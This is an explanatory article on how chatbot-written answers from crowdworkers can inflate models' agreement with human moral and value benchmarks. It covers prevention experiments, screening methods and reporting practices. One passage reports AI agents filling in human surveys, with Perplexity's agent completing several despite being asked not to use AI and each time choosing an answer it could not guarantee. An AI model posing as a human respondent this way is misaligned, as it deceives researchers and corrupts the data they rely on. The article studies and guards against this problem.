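Online-B came out ahead of its rival only when the contaminated reference was used. Popel had built the rival system, so the team had an interest in the result, but WMT's raters had independently ranked that system above Online-B. The raters judged translations against the English source instead of the reference, so the contamination did not affect the official results.

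The raters hired by Kloudová and colleagues gave the edited reference 8.2 out of 10, higher than either system, so a quality check would not have exposed it. It was detected because it was unusually similar to one system's output.

References based on an old model's output can also lower a newer model's score. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) used Hindi references that translators had openly made by correcting an older system's output. Of these, 55% were closer to the old system's output and 24% to that of the newer model the researchers were training. Professional translators passed 13.8 percentage points more of the newer model's segments on all seven quality checks after training than before, yet its BLEU score against these references fell from 37.4 to 36.4. The style guide called for conversational Hindi, but the old references used more formal words.

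Both cases concern translation, where a reference contains many words that can match. A moral verdict is often a single choice, so a copied answer leaves far less evidence. But the error has the same cause, because in each case output scored higher if it resembled the output of the machine that helped produce the reference.

### A narrower human spread

Chatbot answers also tend to make people look more alike. In the earlier example of total variation distance, people split 60 to 40 and the model always gave the majority answer, so D was 0.4. If 30% of the human answers come from a chatbot that also always gives the majority answer, the reference splits 72 to 28 and D falls to 0.28. Whenever the two models have the same distribution of answers, the distance shrinks in proportion to the share of human answers that remain:

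observed D = (1 − m)D

Contamination makes the human reference less varied, so the tested model's lack of variety looks more human even though the model has not changed. In the same example, two randomly chosen people disagree 48% of the time, but two answers from the contaminated reference disagree only 40% of the time. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) groups moral dilemmas by how much people agree on them. If chatbot answers entered such data, some contested dilemmas would be placed in groups with more consensus.

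The average rating may not show that some answers came from a chatbot. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and the chatbot always gives the average human rating, a 30% share of chatbot answers leaves the average unchanged and reduces the standard deviation to 1.67. If the chatbot instead always gave a rating more than about 1.2 standard deviations from the human average, the same share of answers would form a separate cluster and widen the spread.

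Models seem to resemble each other more than people do. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, the leading models gave matching verdicts 91.2% of the time, compared with 88.1% for the human annotators. The difference was larger when they chose which moral principles made an act wrong. The average overlap (the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose) was 0.69 between two models and 0.42 between two people.

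Chatbot answers in the reference data can also push a model's agreement with that data above the human ceiling, the rate at which the supposedly human answers agree with each other. Suppose honest people agree with each other 85% of the time and with both the tested model and the chatbot 80% of the time. Suppose also that chatbot answers agree with each other, and with the tested model, 95% of the time. Once more than a quarter of the reference answers come from the chatbot, the tested model exceeds the ceiling. At 30%, it agrees with the reference answers 84.5% of the time, while they agree with each other 83.8% of the time. Random clicking can produce the same pattern, so exceeding the ceiling is not by itself evidence of chatbot use.

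### What screening leaves behind

Attention checks can raise the share of model-written answers, as they can raise the share of AI agents. Suppose 70% of answers are honest, 20% are careless and 10% are model-written. The check from the earlier examples removes 60% of the careless answers and 5% of the honest ones. If all the model-written answers pass, their share rises from 10% to 11.8%.

The last column of the table shows the effect on a model that agrees with 70% of honest people's answers, 50% of random answers and 95% of answers from the workers' chatbot.

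| Screening | Model-written share | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 68.5% |
| One check | 11.8% | 71.1% |
| Three checks, excluding anyone who fails one | 14.0% | 73.1% |

Without screening, the agreement score is 1.5 points too low, because careless answers lower it more than chatbot answers raise it. One check removes enough careless answers to make the score 1.1 points too high, and three strict checks make it 3.1 points too high. A low failure rate on attention checks, or more consistent answers after screening, therefore does not show that the measured agreement is accurate. Keeping careless answers is not a good solution either, since the two errors would offset each other only by luck.

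Screening workers by how often they agree with others can backfire. In Zhang and colleagues' peer-prediction simulations, scoring workers by plain agreement worked well in some crowds and failed badly in others. When cheaters copied GPT-4, its AUROC in the worst tenth of simulated crowds was 0.45 or lower on three of the four labelling tasks, meaning that cheaters tended to score higher than honest workers. Dismissing the lowest scorers in those crowds would disproportionately remove honest workers and make the data look more consistent.

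### The closest measurement

No study appears to have measured how much covert chatbot use inflates a model's score on a moral or value benchmark. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes AI-generated answers in crowdsourced surveys as an emerging threat to human baselines but does not measure their effect.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment that openly showed workers a model's suggestions. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people on Prolific to label excerpts from community conversations. In the main part, five people read each of 200 excerpts about Covid-19 in New York and chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines. The researchers kept a theme if at least three of the five chose it. Some groups worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

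The researchers then scored each model against the workers' labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a theme in those labels or adds one that isn't there.

| Model tested | Reference from unaided workers | Reference from workers who saw that model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The models' labels were the same in both columns, so the whole increase came from the change in the reference labels. GPT-4's suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about people. Unaided workers found four excerpts in which someone based a health decision on data, while workers who saw the suggestions found 19.

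Workers who accepted the suggestions did not do so to save time. Those who saw suggestions took longer per excerpt than unaided workers, although they also had an extra question to answer. They failed about as many comprehension checks and felt more confident. So a worker can read the material, try to do a good job and still move the reference towards the model.

The experiment is strong evidence that model suggestions inflate model–human agreement, but it is a poor guide to how large the effect usually is. The researchers gave suggestions to everyone in the assisted groups, whereas a covert user has to decide to open a chatbot. They also scored each model against workers who had seen that model's own labels. Agreement between GPT-4 and Llama was only 0.62, so Llama's score would probably have risen much less against workers who had seen GPT-4's labels. Identifying themes in a conversation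 also differs from making moral judgments, though both require interpretation.

The claim that chatbot answers have inflated published scores on moral benchmarks is therefore an inference. There is good evidence that some workers submit model-written answers and that models often agree with each other more than with people. But without a value of m for a particular benchmark, nobody can say how much its scores have risen.

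### Which datasets are exposed

Whether a dataset could contain ChatGPT's answers depends on when people answered the questions, not when the questions were written. *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, for example, reuses ETHICS questions but has new labels from a pool of five annotators.

Two newer benchmarks rely on crowdworkers. *GAIN* (2026), which tests decisions under imperfect norms, has 8,400 human decisions on 1,200 scenarios. Its attention checks are dummy scenarios that specify which action to select. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support users' control over their own choices, 468 Prolific workers rated 900 assistant responses.

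The same concern applies to preference data. People choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If a worker lets a chatbot choose, the new assistant learns the chatbot's preferences as if they were human.

| Human answers | Main use | Date | Before ChatGPT's release? |
|---|---|---|---|
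| ETHICS | Moral benchmark | Collected in 2020 | Yes |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Social norms | Published in 2020 | Yes |
| Moral Stories | Norms, actions and consequences | Published in 2021 | Yes |
| Delphi's moral judgments | Training and testing | Published in 2021 | Yes |
| OpenAI's InstructGPT comparisons | Preference training | Published in 2022 | Yes |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons | Preference training | Published in April 2022 | Yes |
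| Prolific preference data used by Zhang and colleagues | Preference research | Published in 2024 | Probably not |
| *HumanAgencyBench* | Checking AI judges | Published in 2025 | Probably not |
| *GAIN* | Human baseline | Published in 2026 | Probably not |
| New labels in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* | Moral benchmark | Published in 2026 | Probably not |

If workers annotated the data after ChatGPT's release, they could have used it, but the date alone doesn't show that they did. Researchers with a pool of five annotators at least know who did the work, which they usually don't with a large anonymous crowd.

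Old datasets have been public for years, so newer models may have seen them in training. New questions avoid that problem, but crowdworkers may use chatbots to answer them. If a model scores highly on both old and new benchmarks, the two results could be inflated for different reasons.

*HumanAgencyBench* shows how hard such scores are to interpret. OpenAI's o3 had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58 with the average human rating, while individual people had only 0.32 with the average of the others. The researchers took this as support for the quality of AI judges and suggested that workers may have lacked knowledge or time. Workers also had to write explanations of the problems they found, a kind of task that attracts chatbot use. But a few per cent of model-written ratings would not explain such a large gap, so hasty or uninformed human ratings are a more likely cause.

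A Mint article on polling predicts that AI answers will do little harm at first but create a feedback loop that gradually makes survey data resemble public opinion less. This loop is weak while most answers are human. Suppose each round of training pushes a model's answers ten points away from the data it learned from, and 30% of the next round's data comes from that model. If nothing else changes, the gap between the model's answers and human opinion grows to 13 points in the second round and levels off at 14.3 (10/0.7). If the model supplies only 1% of the data, the gap levels off at 10.1. Survey data would keep drifting away from human opinion only if the model-written share kept rising or each round of training introduced a larger bias.

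### When the effect is negligible

At the 1% rate of assistance in the donated ChatGPT histories, model-written answers have too small an effect on an average score to matter. They can raise a true agreement of 70% by at most 0.3 points, whichever chatbot the workers used, while the standard error of that score is about 1.4 points on a benchmark with 1,000 independent questions. If 5% of respondents click at random on yes/no questions, the score falls by 1 point. Carelessness is therefore a more important problem than chatbot use in short rating surveys on well-screened panels.

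A 1% share could still matter when two results are almost tied. If Model B led Model A by 0.2 points on human answers, a 1% share would erase the lead, though few benchmarks could reliably detect a difference that small. The problem is greater for election polls, because people pay attention to narrow leads. In seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election, each with about 1,600 respondents, Mint reports that between 10 and 52 AI respondents could have changed which candidate led. That is 0.6% to 3.3% of the sample, but all of them would have to favour the same side.

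The effect could also be larger in a dataset written by only a few people. Social Chemistry 101 had 137 workers. If each had written the same number of answers and ten had taken all of theirs from a chatbot, about 7% of the answers would be model-written. In the earlier example, that would add 1.8 points to Model A's score, and Model B's measured lead would be less than half a point instead of the true 2 points.

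## Collecting human value data that models have not written

No screening method finds every model-written answer, so researchers also try to stop workers from submitting them. The best evidence on prevention comes from an experiment that Veselovsky and colleagues ran on Prolific in July 2023. They released it as a preprint that year and published it in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025. Two of the six researchers worked for Prolific.

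### The prevention experiment

Workers summarised a medical research abstract of about 400 words in at least 100 words, much as in the earlier MTurk study. On 3 July, 161 workers did this with no instructions about AI. The researchers estimated from a classifier's scores that the rate of language model use was 33% to 35%, depending on how they converted the scores.

On 23 July the researchers randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task, about 80 to each. Some instructions did not mention AI, some asked for a summary "in your own words", and some told workers not to use ChatGPT or other AI and warned that the researchers would be monitoring. The abstract appeared as ordinary text, as a picture, or on a page that blocked copying and pasting. The table gives the classifier's estimate of language model use in each version.

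| Instruction | Ordinary text | Abstract shown as a picture | Copying and pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| AI forbidden, with a warning | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Only the combination of a ban and a technical hurdle nearly halved language model use, from 27.6% to about 16%. The ban alone lowered it by less than four percentage points. Across all nine versions, the ban and both hurdles had statistically significant effects, but the polite request did not.

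These percentages are less certain than the differences between them. According to the preprint by Veselovsky and colleagues, the classifier's probabilities were still badly calibrated after adjustment, so its averages may all be too high or all too low. If false alarms added five points to every percentage, the true rate would have fallen from 22.6% to 10.8%, or by slightly more than half.

Workers reported much less AI use than the classifier estimated. With ordinary text, the share who admitted using AI fell from 15.8% to 3.0% when the instructions banned it, but the classifier's estimate fell only to 24.0%. The ban apparently made workers less willing to admit AI use, even though the researchers promised to pay them regardless of their answers.

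Blocking paste also removes evidence of AI use. Another sign the researchers used was the blank lines that ChatGPT's web page added to copied text, which can't show up if participants can't paste. A fall in paste-based flags after a researcher blocks pasting is therefore weak evidence that fewer participants are using AI.

The hurdles probably worked by making a chatbot less convenient. Workers who admitted using AI took 22% less time overall, but the saving was not significant in the versions with a hurdle. Knowing that researchers were studying AI use among crowdworkers made no clear difference.

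Summaries that the classifier labelled as model-written kept 40% of the abstract's key terms, compared with 31% for the others. They also shared much longer sequences of words with one another, scoring 46% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27%. They might satisfy a requester who wanted good summaries, but a researcher studying how people differ would lose the variation between people.

The ban also had a drawback, because workers who received it kept 5.8% fewer key terms. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that these workers became wary of copying phrases from the abstract. That would matter little in a value survey, which needs sincere answers more than polished ones.

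### Later tests of requests and hurdles

Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment is three years old and tested a writing task. Chatbots can now read a picture of a page, so in a rating survey, blocking copy and paste would stop a worker from copying the question into a chatbot, but not from photographing the screen and clicking the option the chatbot recommends.

In their drone survey, Xu and Malkin told 50 Prolific participants that they wanted the "real opinions of real people" and asked them to agree to work without AI. They flagged none of these participants, compared with 4 of 50 who received no request. The difference could easily be due to chance. A study would need about 550 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 8% to 4%.

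The request had a clearer effect on commercial AI agents. Without it, Claude's agent completed the survey in 17 of 30 attempts and Perplexity's in 21. With it, Claude's agent refused every time, while Perplexity's completed seven surveys and each time chose the answer that it could not guarantee to avoid AI. The request is therefore worth including, since it adds only a sentence, although an agent built to deceive researchers would presumably ignore it.

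Blocking copy and paste worked badly when Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk. Of 51 participants, 29% gave one-word or irrelevant answers, and 14% left no keystroke records, which suggests that they had switched off the survey's script. Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% may still have used a language model. That is far below the 84% they flagged without the block, but they had to use a different method to estimate it. They advise researchers to allow pasting and record it. Researchers can also block pasting and count the attempts, as Rilla's team did.

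*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes full-screen sessions that ended automatically after six warnings, limits on pasting, and questions that participants had to answer correctly to continue. These safeguards removed 35 Prolific workers from its second study, but they can't detect a participant using a language model on a phone.

Warnings can also change how honest people answer. Rilla and colleagues caution that drawing attention to AI may make participants self-conscious or suspicious of one another. A request seems less likely than a threat to have this effect if it explains why the researcher wants personal views and says that "not sure" is an acceptable answer.

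### What each safeguard stops

| Measure | What it stops | What gets past it | Cost and people it shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-checked panel | Invented people, duplicate accounts, many false locations | A verified member who consults a chatbot or starts an agent | Higher price than an open marketplace; people without documents or unwilling to show them |
| Panel recruited at random from addresses | People who join to collect rewards | Occasional carelessness or chatbot use | Slow and expensive; too few members of rare groups |
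| Supervised sessions | Agents and nearly all chatbot use | Answers meant to please the observer | Staff time; people who can't travel or book an appointment |
| Spoken or video answers | Pasted text and most current agents | A chatbot's answer read aloud | Privacy and transcription; people with speech impairments or no private room |
| Fair pay and clear rules on AI | Shortcuts taken out of haste or misunderstanding | Determined cheats | Higher pay; almost nobody |
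| Answers from before late 2022 | ChatGPT's answers altogether | Carelessness and false identities | Little money; anyone whose views have changed, and all new questions |

Identity checks establish who owns an account, but not who answers the questions. The terms of Prolific's double refund for undetected agents reflect this limit. Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* promises the refund only for submissions that the company's own bot check flags, and does not cover answers pasted in from ChatGPT. It also advises against using the bot check in studies that require assistive technology, because it may wrongly flag those participants. Excluding everyone the check flags could therefore remove some disabled people from the sample.

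In live video sessions, participants answer aloud and an experimenter records the answers. Rilla and colleagues describe these sessions as the highest level of verification, but say they need far more staff. If each session takes ten minutes, supervising 1,000 participants takes about 167 hours of an interviewer's time, while supervising a subsample of 100 takes about 17.

A supervised subsample can show whether the unsupervised answers are badly wrong. The seven-platform study used a group tested in person to validate its detection tests and to compare opinions. But a small subsample can't reveal slight contamination. If 60% of 200 supervised people call an act wrong, the margin of error is about seven points, while a few per cent of model-written answers would usually move the result by only one or two. Comparing many questions at once makes the test more sensitive.

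The researcher should also choose at random who gets a supervised session. Otherwise, a difference between the groups may only show that people willing to visit a laboratory have different values. People may still give more respectable answers when someone is watching. Letting them enter their ratings privately, on a computer the researcher controls, reduces that problem while keeping chatbots out.

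Spoken answers are cheaper to collect than live interviews and harder to automate, but they show only that a person spoke. They work better for a small sample of explanations than for hundreds of ratings. A recorded voice can also identify someone, which is a serious drawback when the questions are about sex, religion or crime.

Good pay alone is not enough. Xu and Malkin offered $15 an hour on both MTurk and Prolific, yet suspected AI use was about ten times as common on MTurk. The earlier pay experiments suggest that money helps most when extra effort can improve the work and workers expect someone to check it. Tedium also matters. Justin Sulik told the Association for Psychological Science that researchers who took their own survey, or asked an honest friend to, would often learn that it was frustrating and boring, and that fixing this would make other quality problems easier to address.

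Researchers should tell participants which uses of AI are acceptable. For a value survey, a reasonable rule allows translation and spelling correction but forbids asking a model which answer to choose or what reasons to give. AI translation can slightly alter a moral question, so an official version in the participant's language is better.

Answers collected before ChatGPT's release are valuable because nobody can recreate them. However, as a human reference they describe the people of that time, and they can't cover questions that hardly anyone had considered in 2020, such as whether it is wrong to let a chatbot write a condolence letter.

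A new survey can repeat questions from an older one so that the answers can be compared. If answers have moved towards those of popular chatbots on nearly every subject, contamination by model-written answers is a likely explanation. People have probably changed their minds if the answers have moved only on subjects that were in the news. The comparison is not conclusive, because people may also adopt a chatbot's views after talking to it. Such views are still their own and belong in the human reference data.

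### The proposals in *Nature*

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Folco Panizza and two colleagues. According to the Italian news agency AGI, they argue that researchers can no longer tell whether a respondent is a person, so all survey data are potentially contaminated. They add that false answers can invalidate a study of a small effect if they make up 3% to 7% of the sample.

They recommend using paradata, such as typing speed and pasting, to find answers that a human probably didn't enter. They also want researchers to rely more on participants with verified identities and on probability-based panels, whose operators select people at random.

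The most unusual proposal from Panizza and his colleagues is to test for human weaknesses, using probability puzzles, quick estimates and perceptual tests under time pressure, on which people make predictable mistakes. Most bot tests instead set tasks that machines do badly, and developers then improve the machines. In the proposed tests, an answer that is too perfect would be suspicious. For example, someone who sees a picture of 147 dots for half a second should rarely estimate the exact number.

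The fourth proposal is to weight answers instead of deleting them. *KI verfälscht Online-Forschung mit Fake-Umfragen*, an article on the Swiss news site Watson, explains the method. Researchers compare each submission with known patterns in human and AI answers to calculate the probability that it came from a real person. An answer with a probability of 0.9 then counts nine times as much as one with 0.1.

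Weighting each answer by its chance of being human avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but it doesn't recover the views of people whom the detector wrongly flags. Suppose a survey asks whether an act is wrong and gets 1,000 answers. People write 900 of them, and 60% of those call the act wrong. A model writes the other 100, and all of them call it wrong. If a detector flags 90 of the model's answers and 18 of the human ones, a flagged answer has a 17% chance of being human and an unflagged one has a 99% chance.

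| Treatment of flagged answers | Share calling the act wrong |
|---|---|
| Count every answer equally | 64.0% |
| Weight by the probability of being human | 61.1% |
| Delete flagged answers | 60.4% |
| True human share | 60.0% |

Weighting does slightly worse than deletion here because the flagged group's total weight of 18 matches the number of people in it, but the model wrote most of its answers. The probability that a flagged answer is human also depends on how common model-written answers are. With the same detector, it would be 69% if models wrote only 1% of the answers. A researcher who borrows probabilities from another study could therefore give flagged answers far too much or too little weight.

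Tests that look for typical human errors have a similar problem, because people differ. A statistician may solve a probability puzzle that most people get wrong, and so be mistaken for a model. In Prolific's small pilot, tests using visual illusions wrongly flagged nearly three in ten surveys completed by humans. A designer can also instruct an agent to make mistakes. Rilla and colleagues expect tasks that exploit models' current weaknesses to stop being useful as models improve, and models may also get better at imitating human error. A person who answers the puzzle unaided and then asks a chatbot about the moral questions could still pass.

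Other researchers think the comment's general warning is exaggerated. Andrew Gordon of Prolific told Retraction Watch that there was very little evidence of AI agents on nearly all the platforms people actually use, and called MTurk "the wild west of online sampling". Leib Litman of CloudResearch told the Association for Psychological Science that the large quality problem online is "not bots, it's humans". Both companies sell access to human participants, but the evidence from screened panels mostly supports these claims.

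The threshold of 3% to 7% also matters less for an average agreement score than for a small experimental effect. Suppose a tested model agrees with people 70% of the time and with the workers' chatbot 95% of the time. If the chatbot wrote 5% of the answers, the tested model's score would rise by only 1.25 points. Of the four proposals, random recruitment looks the most useful for a human reference, because it reduces carelessness and false identities as well as the incentive to use an agent.

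### What researchers do about suspected AI use

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (June 2026) reports how researchers handle the problem. Between August 2025 and March 2026, 162 people completed its questionnaire, and the analysis covers 155 responses, most of them from people in language technology and other engineering fields. The survey's organisers note that researchers worried about AI were probably more likely to take part. Nine respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the questionnaire.

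Overall, 44% of crowdsourcing researchers had seen model-written answers, compared with 60% of those with more than five years' experience. Experienced researchers may have run more studies or become better at spotting AI text, so the higher rate doesn't show that their workers used AI more.

Almost all of the 44 had expected workers to use AI, and 31 had taken precautions. About two-thirds of those 31 had warned workers, 61% had used attention checks and 32% had disabled copying and pasting. Attention checks were a poor choice because language models pass them easily. Of the ten who expected AI use but did nothing, half did not know what to do.

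The 44 researchers also treated suspect data in very different ways, and some used more than one approach.

| What they did | Share of the 44 |
|---|---|
| Excluded the answers | 57% |
| Kept them with a label | 27% |
| Set them aside for separate analysis | 25% |
| Kept them without special treatment | 14% |
| Rejected the worker's submission | 39% |
| Blocked the worker | 39% |
| Took no action against the worker | 30% |

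Two datasets with the same contamination could therefore look different after publication. Labeling suspect answers and keeping them is the best of these practices for a benchmark, because other researchers can then repeat the analysis with and without them. Rejecting or blocking workers is harder to justify when writing style is the sole evidence. Only five of the 44 had used an automated detector.

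Researchers disagree about when AI use is acceptable. Of 120 who gave a substantive answer, 14 said never, while 61 described situations in which some help might be acceptable. Twenty-two mentioned editing or grammar, including polishing answers that contain a worker's own opinions. Workers who don't know a requester's view can easily break an unstated rule.

The questionnaire also included a question about what platforms should do, but the paper does not report how many respondents wanted each kind of support. Elsewhere, researchers have made specific requests. Xu and Malkin want easier ways to report suspected AI use, reputation systems that workers can't escape by opening a new account, and ready-made scripts for recording paste events. They also suggest a locked-down browser like those used for examinations. Rilla and colleagues ask for terms of service that prohibit unauthorised AI use,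 and for refunds when it occurs.

If it becomes easier to report workers, they will need a way to appeal, since a false accusation could shut them out of many studies. A locked-down browser would prevent easy chatbot use on the same computer, but it would exclude people who can't or won't install it, and it wouldn't catch workers who use a chatbot on their phone. Ready-made scripts are the most practical request, because researchers could use them to compare studies by the same measure.

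### Reporting the uncertainty

Xu and Malkin observe that papers often report little about data quality beyond mentioning attention checks or manual review. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026), a study of privacy warnings with 44 participants, gives more detail. It reports that the researchers restricted pasting and asked participants to commit to not using chatbots, and it gives the exact wording in an appendix. It also reports that they did not screen for AI-written answers, because no foolproof method exists.

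A value benchmark should report where and when people answered, what the rules on AI use were, how the researchers screened the answers and whom they excluded. It should also report each model's agreement with the human answers, recomputed for several plausible rates of contamination. In this invented example, two models answer 2,000 yes/no moral questions.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Platform and participants | Prolific; 600 residents of the United States; 40 questions each |
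| Dates | 2–6 March 2026 |
| Pay | $2.50 for a typical time of ten minutes |
| AI rules | Spelling and translation tools allowed; asking AI for an answer or a reason forbidden; no loss of pay for admitting it; full wording in the appendix |
| Screens | Two attention checks before the moral questions; Prolific's bot check; paste records on one open-ended question |
| Exclusions | 9 failed both attention checks, 4 failed the bot check, 5 pasted an answer or admitted AI use; 2 people appear in two groups, so 584 remain; all 600 received payment |
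| Agreement before exclusions | Model A 73.6%, Model B 72.7% |
| Agreement after exclusions | Model A 74.0%, Model B 73.0%; margin of error for the difference 0.8 points |
| Agreement with three popular chatbots | Model A 92%, Model B 80% |

The researchers don't know how many model-written or careless answers remain. They therefore extend the earlier correction to cover both:

H = (observed agreement − mM − c/2) / (1 − m − c)

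As before, m is the share of answers written by models, M is the tested model's agreement with the chatbots, and H is its agreement with people, here only careful ones. The new term, c, is the share of answers that people clicked at random. For m, 1% matches the donated ChatGPT histories, 4% matches the corrected estimate for Prolific in the seven-platform study, and 10% is deliberately pessimistic.

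| Model-written share | Model A, no random answers | Model B, no random answers | Model A, 3% random | Model B, 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.0% | 73.0% | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| 1% | 73.8% | 72.9% | 74.6% | 73.6% |
| 4% | 73.3% | 72.7% | 74.0% | 73.4% |
| 10% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.8% | 73.0% |

Each model's estimated agreement with people changes by less than three points across the whole table, so the researchers can reasonably report that both models agree with people a little under three-quarters of the time. The ranking is less secure because Model A's lead disappears if models wrote more than about 8% of the answers. The lead is larger than its margin of error, which would normally be enough to rank Model A first, but here the researchers can reasonably report that ranking only if they state the 8% condition.
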